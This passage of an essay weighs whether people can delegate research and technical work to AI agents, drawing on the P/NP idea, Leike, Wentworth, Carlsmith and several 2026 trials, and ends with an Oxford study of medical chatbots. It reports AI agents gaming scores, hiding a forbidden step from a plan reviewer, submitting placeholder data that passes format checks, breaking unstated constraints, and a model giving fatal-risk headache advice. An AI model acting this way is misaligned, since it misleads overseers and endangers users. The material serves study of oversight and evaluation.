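A review posted beneath Wentworth's essay accepts much of this but objects that he left out the main reason for hope, that people can understand an idea more easily than they can invent it. Otherwise, the reviewer says, someone who solved alignment would be no more able to convince others than someone with a wrong solution. Even so, the reviewer says a laboratory would have to move one step at a time, reflect at length on what the AI proposes and have strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A reckless laboratory that consulted its own AI would be in the same position as the client in the video.

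Computer science has a precise version of the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Suppose a university has to fit 300 exams into ten time slots so that no student has two at once. There are 10³⁰⁰ ways to assign the exams, and no known method finds a workable timetable quickly in every case. But to check a finished timetable, a computer only has to confirm that no two exams with a student in common are in the same slot, which means checking at most 44,850 pairs.

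Problems like this belong to a class called NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. In the example, the question is whether a workable timetable exists, and the proof is the timetable. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer from scratch within such a limit. Every question in P is also in NP, and most computer scientists believe that NP contains others too, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some questions have proofs that can be checked quickly but no general method that answers them quickly.

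This supports delegation less than it seems to, because NP includes only problems whose answers are quick to check. As far as anyone knows, many problems don't qualify. For instance, when no workable timetable exists, there may be no short proof of that. And whether students will find a timetable bearable isn't a mathematical question until someone defines "bearable". Wentworth's client is in trouble because he lacks the acceptance criteria that come with a problem in NP, which are complete enough for a machine to apply.

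Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, extends the principle well beyond mathematics in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argues that if AI produces most alignment research, people can spend their time evaluating it, which is much easier than producing it. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and companies judge their employees with far less effort than the employees put into their jobs. He also gives exceptions. Dietary supplements are often bad because buyers would need a laboratory to test them, and it is easier to sign one's name than to tell whether a signature is genuine.

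Leike's main evidence for research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A NeurIPS paper takes over 1,000 hours to write, by his estimate, and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet when the organisers sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike finds this remarkably high for so little effort. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that reviewing is unreliable, since about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

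The two figures are compatible. If the committees disagree about 23 papers in 100, and each rejects half the papers the other accepts, then each accepts about 23. Both accept roughly 12 and both reject roughly 65. Committees that picked 23 papers at random would agree about 65% of the time, so 77% is only about 12 points better than chance. Each committee rejects about 85% of the papers the other rejects, but accepts only half of those the other accepts. Part of this gap arises because rejections are more common.

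The figures therefore give some support to the view that rejecting bad papers is easier than ranking good ones, which is an objection to Leike's argument. Alignment researchers need to rank good work because they have to decide which of many competent-looking ideas to build on. Leike reports that committees agreed 94% of the time about accepting the papers rated highest, so outstanding work may be easier to recognise than good work. But acceptance by a conference shows only that a paper impressed its reviewers. Psychologists built on some published findings for years before others tried and failed to repeat them. A laboratory with many AI researchers could tolerate some such mistakes if it pursued many directions at once and followed up its results, as long as nothing critical depended on a single result.

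Even where checking work is easier than producing it, the checking may not be good enough. Suppose a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 500 to check properly. Leike's principle holds, and delegating the writing saves time. But a reviewer who spends only 12 hours on the paper and misses the decisive flaw will also have found checking easy. In the cost model, Leike's principle is about *E*, the time spent checking, while Wentworth is worried about *u*.

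Leike acknowledges a form of this problem. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model. If a malicious AI wrote training code that did this, a reviewer who didn't know of the trick would miss it. He also says that when code is too dangerous to run without review, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden fault.

### The air-conditioner dispute

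In 2022, Wentworth and another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, argued over whether ordinary buyers notice serious flaws in what they buy, using a portable air conditioner as the example. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Wentworth (2022) looked up the top-rated new model on Amazon, which averaged 4.7 stars out of five. It had a single hose, which blew hot air from the room out of the window. Outside air leaked into the house to replace it, which undid some of the cooling on a hot day. With a second hose, the machine could have drawn in outdoor air to carry the heat away, instead of using air from the room.

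Only four of the 104 reviews gave the machine one star, and none of the reviews Wentworth saw mentioned the problem. He claimed that buyers would gladly pay for a second hose if they understood the problem, and that manufacturers left it out because buyers didn't understand. He expected that even if AI advanced slowly, people would likewise fix only the faults they noticed, and the dangerous faults would be the ones they missed.

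Christiano replied that a single hose made the machine about 25–30% less efficient, which many people might accept for the convenience. He also thought Wentworth should have been more suspicious of a clever argument that contradicted so many buyers' experience. Official efficiency ratings and tests by Wirecutter, a product-review site, seemed to support Christiano. But Wentworth found that the official ratings gave 80% of the weight to a test in which it was only 3°F warmer outdoors than indoors, so the leaking air hardly mattered. Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine. Christiano agreed that the official test was too generous to single-hose machines but kept his estimate.

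Wentworth announced his own test in advance in *Preregistration*. He would attach a second hose made of cardboard to his single-hose air conditioner, run it in a closed bedroom on a hot day, and measure how much cooler the room became than the air outside. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least half, and his best guess was that the difference would double. Christiano predicted an increase of 33–43%.

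Both predictions were too high. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, published that June, Wentworth reported that the second hose increased the difference by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, so the machine did not cause most of the difference. The last column below subtracts those 13.1°F from every reading.

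| Fan | Cooler than outdoors, one hose | Cooler than outdoors, two hoses | Increase | Increase after subtracting 13.1°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% | 28% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% | 63% |

Wentworth corrected the data differently, by comparing the indoor temperatures directly with the indoor temperature when the machine was off. He found that on the high setting the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, about twice as much. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not planned it in advance. The corrections disagree partly because the weather cooled before he took the readings with the machine off. The measure the two men had agreed on doesn't fit either man's view of the hose, though the data could be consistent with both.

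The test measured only how much the flaw matters, so even a more precise result wouldn't have shown whether buyers notice it. An engineer who commented on the results pointed out that the machine had cooled the room to a comfortable temperature, about 66°F, with one hose. Two-hose machines are also on sale, so people who buy the single-hose kind may prefer it. Wentworth answered that adding a $20 hose to a machine costing $300 to $500 would be worthwhile even if it helped much less than he thought. Someone could settle the question by explaining the leak to one group of buyers but not another and comparing their choices. But Wentworth said before the test that he had picked the example because it suited his view, so even that result would be weak evidence about products in general.

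If Wentworth is right about the hose, the knowledge that buyers lacked fits into a few sentences. They didn't need to be nearly expert in air conditioning, but they did need someone to tell them to ask about the hose. The example therefore gives more support to his claim that unnoticed flaws persist than to the claim that a good client must be an expert. Wentworth himself understood the physics and wrote down his measure before the test, but it still measured mostly the wrong thing. Because he had also taken readings with the machine off, he was able to find and correct a mistake he hadn't foreseen.

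### Research that experiments can check

Such mistakes are easier for a client to find in some kinds of research than in others. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it. They can judge what he calls "number go up" work by a single measure, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion. Ordinary science is harder to judge, because researchers must also decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. But they can test rival interpretations with further experiments, and sometimes use formal methods such as mathematical proof, which a computer may be able to check. People have a good record of judging ordinary science, and Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is of this kind.

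Conceptual research has no experiments or proofs to settle disputes, so people reach a view by thinking and arguing, without ever seeing the answer. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and, within alignment research, planning an overall strategy and describing how an AI system might become dangerous before any has. Experts in such fields disagree persistently, which makes him doubt how well they could evaluate an AI's contributions.

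This division explains part of the disagreement between Leike and Wentworth. Most of Leike's examples have outcomes that people can observe, such as a final score or a phone's battery life, and he says it is hard to tell when conceptual alignment work is making progress. Wentworth wants clients to understand how systems that don't yet exist will fail, and much of that is conceptual. The two could agree on how hard each kind of research is to check and still disagree on how much alignment research is conceptual.

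Carlsmith also weakens Leike's argument, shared by the reviewer of Wentworth's essay, that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, human researchers couldn't make progress either. People who evaluate a colleague's work usually know something about the colleague, for instance that she is honestly trying to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI, so the same paper may need a more thorough check if an AI wrote it.

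Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first. AI systems could then run many experiments on ways to evaluate AI's work, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge or examining what happens inside a model. With better evaluation methods, people could trust AI with more conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that matching the best human alignment researchers won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If it does, people may need AI's help with conceptual research before they have a good way to check it.

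### Two trials from 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents research targets that a computer could measure. The team, mostly based at Anthropic, chose ten known faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and picked three to five public benchmarks for each. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train a small model to score better. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents never saw the test questions, and the program disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

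The researchers also hid one benchmark for each of the ten faults from the agents, and for every fault the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on that benchmark. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly all the faults in longer simulated conversations that had not been used to choose the methods. The faults did not disappear. In two sets of runs on sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

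For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults they worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. But the agents could look at their scores and try again, while the human researchers had to submit their ideas untested. The AI result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

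Another of their experiments is more informative about what a principal needs to know. They started 30 runs from an idea by one of the human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so the experts' knowledge of methods made no measurable difference. The acceptance criteria did matter, because agents that worked towards a single benchmark found methods that failed to carry over to other tests. The researchers had to know which measures would together capture a fault such as deception, and they validated each benchmark at length before using it. This took expertise, but they could then reuse the benchmarks for hundreds of attempts with little extra effort.

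They also had to watch for cheating, which they found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, an agent imitated the format of a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed its plans. None of these attempts became a reported result, but a client who saw only the scores might not have known about them. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

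In another experiment, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a combined measure of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working towards the same kind of measure the researchers used to judge the result.

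Kirgis and colleagues gave agents much less clearly defined goals. They took research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. An agent running on Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, giving the persona paper two out of six and the detector paper one.

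The agents did all the engineering themselves, and their first ideas resembled those the authors had started with. They then tested these ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on them too quickly. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

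None of this was hard to notice. The original authors were confident in their verdicts, and the AI reviewers the agents consulted had raised many of the same objections. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient about early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. In the cost model, these were failures of *p*, the chance of an acceptable result, rather than of *u*.

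This supports Leike less than it seems to. People and even AI reviewers could recognise bad research that the agents couldn't improve, but the human judges had spent months on the same questions, so their verdicts don't show what a less expert client would have noticed. The AI reviewers' rejections are also hard to interpret because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, there was no good paper among the results, so the reviewers might have rejected anything.

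The trials support only part of Carlsmith's division. Both used Opus 4.8, which makes the contrast more informative than if the models had differed. Chen and colleagues' agents did "number go up" work, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents did ordinary experimental science. The results fit Carlsmith's view that "number go up" work is easier to automate. But neither trial included conceptual research, so they cannot show whether it is harder still. The judges also had no trouble evaluating the ordinary science, so it did not fail for the reason that concerns Carlsmith most, which is that research can be hard to evaluate.

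Two case studies are also a very small sample. If agents could produce an acceptable paper three times out of four, they would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. NeurIPS itself rejects roughly three quarters of submissions, on the figures above, so two rejections alone would prove little. The low marks and detailed criticisms are stronger evidence, because neither paper came close to acceptance. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, while Chen and colleagues were testing a model from the company most of them work with. The standards also differed, since beating an untrained model is much easier than writing a paper for a leading conference.

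A better test would give agents the same question with and without a measured target. The detector question would suit this test because an expert could prepare datasets in which the changes are already known and score each detector on how many it finds. In Kirgis and colleagues' trial, the agents had to choose the data themselves, and both sets of human reviewers objected to their choices. If agents succeeded with the prepared datasets, that would suggest they had mainly lacked good acceptance criteria, which an expert could write once for many attempts. If they still failed, a better specification of that kind would not have been enough.

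## Building engineers writing requests for AI agents

Jiang and Dong (2026), two researchers at Syracuse University, have run a test much like this one in building engineering. *Buildrix* describes an open platform where engineers contribute finished projects so that AI agents can attempt the same work. The pilot covers eight projects. Five are about running buildings, such as shifting a building's electricity use to other times of day or calibrating a simple model of how it gains and loses heat. The other three involve predicting a building's occupancy a day ahead, collecting weather data, and modeling a heat pump's cooling performance.

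The agents worked from up to three versions of each request. The first was the engineer's original text. The second was a structured version, produced by having an AI reviewer question the engineer until every part of the request was clear. The third added the engineer's advice on method. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted each version at three levels of reasoning effort, with no human help during the run. A program scored each agent's files from 0 to 100 against data the agent had not seen. A run counted as a success only if it delivered everything required and met every passing threshold.

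### What an hour of questions added

The AI reviewer rated each request on seven dimensions, including its objective and how to evaluate the results, and asked about anything vague or missing. The objective was clear in four of the eight first requests, and no other dimension was clear in any of them. The reviewer asked 361 questions, or about 45 per project. Of these, 30% were about the scoring rubric, 14% about the choice and division of data, and 12% about the output format. Evaluation also took the longest to settle, with a median of 12.5 further rounds of questions.

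In the weather project, for example, the engineer's first request asked for the data but did not mention that the files should have columns for coordinates. All nine runs by Anthropic's Claude models retrieved the right data but failed because those columns were missing. On other projects, agents delivered one combined file instead of seven daily ones, or a forecast that started at the wrong time.

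On the seven projects that had both a first and a structured request, the mean score rose from 27 to 75 and the success rate from 5% to 76%. Every model improved, by between 33 and 62 points. The choice of model mattered less, since the six models' average scores on structured requests ranged only from 66 to 84. An AI grader also assigned a main cause to each failure:

| | First request | Structured request | Structured request with advice |
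|---|---|---|---|
| Graded runs | 126 | 143 | 142 |
| Failed runs | 120 | 30 | 45 |
| Unclear requirements | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty tools or set-up | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| The agent's own work | 4 | 19 | 30 |

The engineers took a median of 65 minutes and 16 rounds of questions to complete a request. They reported that the projects had taken them 8 to 160 hours. The longest session lasted 133 minutes, just over a quarter of the time the shortest project took. In the cost model, raising the success rate from 5% to 76% on an eight-hour project saves an expert nearly six hours on average, and specifying the project takes about one hour. Nobody recorded how long it would take to check the results.

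The improvement is smaller than it looks, though, because the program graded results from the first requests against requirements that those requests had never stated. In most of the 101 failures that the grader attributed to unclear requirements, the agent had done reasonable engineering work but delivered it in a form the program could not check. If an engineer could have used all 101 results, the success rate on first requests would have been about 85%, higher than on structured ones. That estimate is too high, since a forecast for the wrong hours may be useless. But an engineer who received one combined file could ask the agent to split it, and the pilot did not allow such follow-ups. An agent's run took nine minutes on average and cost 58 cents, so a rough request followed by a few corrections might have done nearly as well as an hour of questions.

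Some of the questions may also have been necessary only because a program would mark the work. A colleague reading a weather file would not need to know its exact column names in advance. But when work goes straight into other software, an agent must get the format right to finish the job.

### Advice that held the agents back

When Jiang and Dong added the engineers' knowledge of how to do the work to the structured requests, the mean score fell from 77 to 74 and the success rate from 79% to 68%. In 142 pairs of otherwise identical runs, adding this knowledge raised the score in 40, lowered it in 59 and made no difference in 43.

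The heat-pump project shows how advice can do harm. The engineer's own model scored 94.4. Of the 18 runs that received the engineer's workflow, 15 followed it step by step and also scored 94.4. Eleven other runs examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature and scored between 99.5 and 100. They discovered that the heat pump operates differently when it is cool outside, which the engineer's method had missed. At most three of these 11 runs had received the workflow.

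The advice did more damage on a project about choosing between thermal models of a building. It steered the agents towards more complicated models and heavier testing, and successful runs fell from 12 to 6 out of 18. On the calibration project, though, advice raised the average score by 7 points.

With only eight projects, the overall harm could be due to chance. Advice lowered the average score on six projects and raised it on two. If advice made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time. Four of the 15 extra failures also came from faulty tools or setup, which the advice is unlikely to have caused.

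The agents' success without advice matters more to the argument against delegation than whether advice does harm. Most runs succeeded with structured requests that specified what to deliver and how to judge it. Chen and colleagues' agents likewise did about as well without the human researchers' ideas as with them. Both results suggest that people delegating a task can leave the method out of a specification if the acceptance criteria are good enough.

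The heat-pump project also shows that a person delegating a task can set a test without knowing how to get the best score on it. The engineer did not know about the cool-weather mode, but agents that found it scored higher because the score depended on the model's accuracy. A rubric that gave marks for following the engineer's workflow would have penalised the better model.

Still, writing the criteria may take knowledge of the method. An engineer who has built such models knows what accuracy is achievable, and that a model can be accurate on average but make large errors on cold days. We can't tell from the pilot how much of this knowledge the criteria required, because every contributor had all of it.

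### Requests written with hindsight

The contributors had also finished their projects before they wrote the requests. When the reviewer asked what the output should contain, they could look at their own finished work. On two projects, the passing thresholds were so close to the engineers' own results that the engineers scored only 27 and 56. Someone starting a new project would have to guess at such thresholds or leave them open, so 65 minutes is probably too low an estimate for new work.

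Seven of the eight projects came from people who described themselves as builders of AI agents. They presumably knew better than most engineers what an agent needs to be told, but none of their first requests was complete. Engineers who don't build agents might need more questions. Nobody wrote a request for work outside their own field, so the pilot measures how long specification takes an expert (*S*) but not how much expertise it requires (*f*).

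The engineers had already finished the work, so they could also catch bad results. On the weather project, OpenAI's models could not reach the internet because someone had left networking off in their test environment. Nine runs filled the required files with placeholder values, which passed the format checks and scored 50. On another project, which tested how a building responds to requests to use less electricity, eight runs on the structured request replaced the required simulations with rough substitutes and delivered a placeholder instead of a working model. The Claude models searched the computer, found a copy of the simulation software and scored 100 every time.

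Jiang and Dong discuss these runs under the heading "Stronger models make failure less visible". They worry that people will trust more capable agents more readily and check their work less. This is plausible, but they did not compare how noticeable the failures of strong and weak models were, or observe anyone checking the results. The pilot does show that a format check alone would have accepted made-up weather data. The scoring program did better because it had the real data for comparison. Someone who delegates data collection doesn't usually have that data, and would need another way to notice made-up values, such as looking up a few of them elsewhere.

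### What agents ask about

The reviewer in the pilot suggests an answer to the argument against delegation. If an AI system draws out the specification by asking the principal questions, which is called elicitation, she only has to be able to answer them. She doesn't need to know in advance what a good specification contains. This works only if the system asks, and agents seldom do unless someone has set them up to.

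For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote complete requests for 48 computer tasks, then made each one vague or incomplete in several ways. In one complete request, the agent is asked to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the vague version, it is asked to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. The version without a goal includes where the file is and what the agent must not do with it, but not what to produce. Other versions are unclear about the context, such as which data source to trust, or the constraints, such as which files the agent may not open.

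Five models attempted every version of every task three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and runs its tools. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how the agents would have done with answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average for the same model and harness on the complete request. The table shows the results for requests with information missing.

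| Missing from the request | Agent asked | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked questions most often when the request left out the goal, but even then in fewer than a third of runs. When the constraints were missing, they almost never asked, and they finished the task about as often as they did with a complete request. A likely reason is that an agent gets stuck without a goal but can carry on without a constraint. The principal may not notice anything wrong, because the finished work looks the same.

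The 0% partly reflects how the researchers wrote these versions. In a task about scheduling a meeting, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation files. The incomplete version drops the ban and tells the agent to use any of this material that "appears useful", so an agent that opens the files is following instructions. The vague version is a fairer test because it still forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material, which gives a careful agent some reason to ask. Across all tasks with vague constraints, agents asked in only 5.8% of runs and broke the constraints in more than half.

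How often an agent asks clarifying questions also depends on its harness. On vague or incomplete requests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in OpenClaw. Harness developers can therefore probably make agents ask more often without waiting for better models. But more questions about goals would not help much with constraints that neither the user nor the agent has thought of.

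Answers help agents a good deal when they do ask questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 500 real reports of problems in open-source software, each with tests that could judge a proposed fix. They used a language model to cut the reports down to vague summaries, which they gave to coding agents. Another model played the user. It answered the agents' questions from the full report, or told them it didn't have the information if the answer wasn't there.

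When their instructions required them to ask questions, agents using Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many problems as they did with the full reports. The figure for Llama 3.1, an older model, was 54%. Without that requirement, the agents almost never asked. Even when the prompt said that questions were critical to success, Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 18% of the vague summaries, and another model, Qwen 3 Coder, never asked. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, though the low rates in AM-BENCH come from models released in 2026.

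The agents also differed in how much they asked of the user. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the software should behave and how it was failing. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, asked roughly six and got only slightly more information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the person who reported the problem would not know. An agent that looks things up itself saves the user time and avoids asking questions the user can't answer.

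### What questions cannot draw out

In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user had read the full report, which contained everything needed. The engineers in the Buildrix pilot could answer their reviewer because they had done the work. Both studies show that questions can recover what a person knows but has not written down, but they provide much less evidence about people who never had that knowledge.

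A good question can sometimes make up for this, because it can contain the expert knowledge. Asking the woman with glasses about dry eyes would alert her to the risk. In Petridis and colleagues' study of how professionals write specifications, a software engineer worried that an AI system told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, when a simpler service would be enough. To rule that out, he had to know about both options. But if the system asked who would maintain the database, someone who knew neither option could answer.

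The same engineer wished that AI systems would stop and ask what he really wanted. Participants' specifications averaged 346 words for an AI system and 175 for a colleague. All 16 participants described the outputs they wanted from the AI, half named the sources it should use, and some also prescribed the steps. If the Buildrix results carry over to such projects, describing the outputs was worth the effort, but prescribing the steps may not have been.

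Acceptance criteria are harder to get from an outsider, and the Buildrix reviewer's questions were mainly about them. Suppose the owner of a building wants a model of its heat pump but doesn't know how large an error she can accept. The AI could ask what the model is for and, if she wants to decide whether to replace the heat pump, work out how accurate the model needs to be. But then the AI has written the test for its own work. If it sets the accuracy threshold too low or chooses a measure that hides the worst errors, she will approve the test and later the model without knowing that anything is wrong. She could pay an engineer to review the criteria.

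Questions also fail when the principal has the relevant knowledge but hasn't decided what she wants. One of Petridis and colleagues' participants said that people often don't have "a clear picture" of what they want when a project starts. The researchers suggest that an AI system should show the principal a rough draft, such as an outline or a single finished paragraph, because it is easier to recognise what one wants than to describe it. They also suggest a test run, in which the system does a small version of the whole job before starting the real one. No one has evaluated either idea yet.

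Reacting to a draft takes no expertise, but a test run requires more of the user. In the researchers' example, a system preparing a literature review can't access an important library of papers, so it takes everything from a free archive. A user who knows the field can name other libraries to try. A newcomer may not realise that anything is missing.

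## Members of the public asking chatbots for medical advice

Someone who falls ill is often a newcomer of this kind. She can describe how she feels and knows she wants to find out whether to go to hospital, but she may not know which symptoms a doctor would ask about. Many people now take such questions to chatbots. ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

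*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford trial published in Nature Medicine, measured how much consulting a chatbot helps. In the trial, 1,298 adults in the UK acted as the patient in medical scenarios. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named every condition they thought relevant. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which were leading language models when the trial took place in autumn 2024. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a site they trusted, such as the NHS website.

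Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included any condition on their combined list.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing care and significantly better at naming conditions, with a score of more than 40% according to Science News. So the chatbots did not help people choose care, and they seem to have made people worse at identifying conditions. This may be because a web page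 about an illness lists the symptoms that matter, so readers can compare them with their own, but nobody has tested this explanation.

People didn't seem to notice that the chatbots had failed to help. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes. Participants in every group also tended to underestimate how urgent their case was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

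### Where the right answers were lost

The loss was much smaller for the choice of care than for conditions, mainly because the models themselves were not very good at choosing care. Given every fact, they still chose wrongly about 44 times in 100, while people using them chose wrongly at least 56 times in 100. Perfect communication would therefore have removed only about a fifth of the wrong choices. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI, suggests that models choose care poorly because they learn mostly from textbooks and case reports, with much less exposure to the decision-making that doctors learn through experience.

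The models clearly had the knowledge to identify relevant conditions, so the loss must have arisen in the conversation. Bean and colleagues searched the transcripts to see how often a model mentioned a relevant condition at any point.

| | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
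| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios, but mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 points before the models gave their suggestions and by at least 34 points afterwards. On a simple count, specification would account for somewhat less than half of the loss, and participants' use of the answers for the rest.

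This division is less clear in the transcripts. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these participants later mentioned more symptoms, either unprompted or in reply to the model's questions. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little basis for suggesting anything else.

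But some of the early loss came from the models. Two of them focused on a minor detail in a message, in one case a mention of Saudi Arabia, instead of the symptoms. In two other conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then made its response worse by adding wrong answers when the participant supplied more detail.

The later loss is partly a failure of verification. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of their suggestions were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. A general practitioner who co-authored the trial says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing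 yourself* that some participants may have missed or forgotten the correct suggestion.

A poor specification can also make the answer harder to use. If a patient leaves out the fact that would distinguish two illnesses, a good answer will mention both, and she has to choose between them. Poor specification may therefore account for some of the 34-point gap. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. It did not penalise wrong conditions, so a model that listed many had more chances to be right than a person who named one or two. Another experiment could separate the two causes by showing participants the answer a model gives to the full scenario. If they still named the wrong condition, missing facts could not be the explanation.

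### Two descriptions of the same headache

Two participants described the student's terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o and received opposite advice. One received advice to rest in a dark, quiet room for a possible migraine or tension headache. The other received advice to go to an emergency room at once because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage. The scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), so following the advice to rest could have been fatal.

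The researchers present this as an example of a model answering similar messages inconsistently. But Bean and colleagues also note that only the second participant said the headache had come on suddenly. Doctors treat a sudden, severe headache as a warning sign of bleeding. The second participant also called it the worst headache ever and asked what to do, so we can't tell from the two conversations which words changed the advice. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that the reason for the different answers is unknown. The first answer was poor even given what the participant had written, since GPT-4o linked a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, among other symptoms, to meningitis in the other conversation. The chatbot could at least have asked how the headache began.

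The first participant had read that the headache was sudden but didn't know that this mattered. Patients generally know that they want to get better and to avoid both a dangerous delay and a pointless trip to hospital. They also know most of the facts about their symptoms, or can find them out by paying attention. But a patient who has to decide alone which facts to report needs to know which symptoms distinguish a dangerous illness from a harmless one, and that is a large part of what doctors learn.

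A patient needs no medical knowledge to answer when someone asks whether her headache came on suddenly. The premise that a good specification takes near-expertise is therefore roughly true when a patient must write the specification herself, but false when she only has to answer a good doctor's questions. Bean and colleagues similarly say that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. The general practitioner writing in Business Standard adds that medical schools have taught this kind of questioning for decades.

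Questions would not prevent the later loss, when participants had to choose among suggestions. A doctor considering two diagnoses usually explains what would distinguish them and recommends what to do next, rather than leaving the patient to pick one. A chatbot could do the same, and patients again would not need to study medicine. But a firmer recommendation helps only if it is right, and these models chose the right level of care little more than half the time.

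One participant found a way to check the model's suggestions without much medical knowledge, by holding back some information and later testing the suggestions against it. For example, someone with gallstones might not mention that the pain is on the upper right side of the belly, then see whether the suggested illness would cause pain there. The test is clever, but the model has to give its first answer without a fact it may need.

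### Scenarios written by doctors

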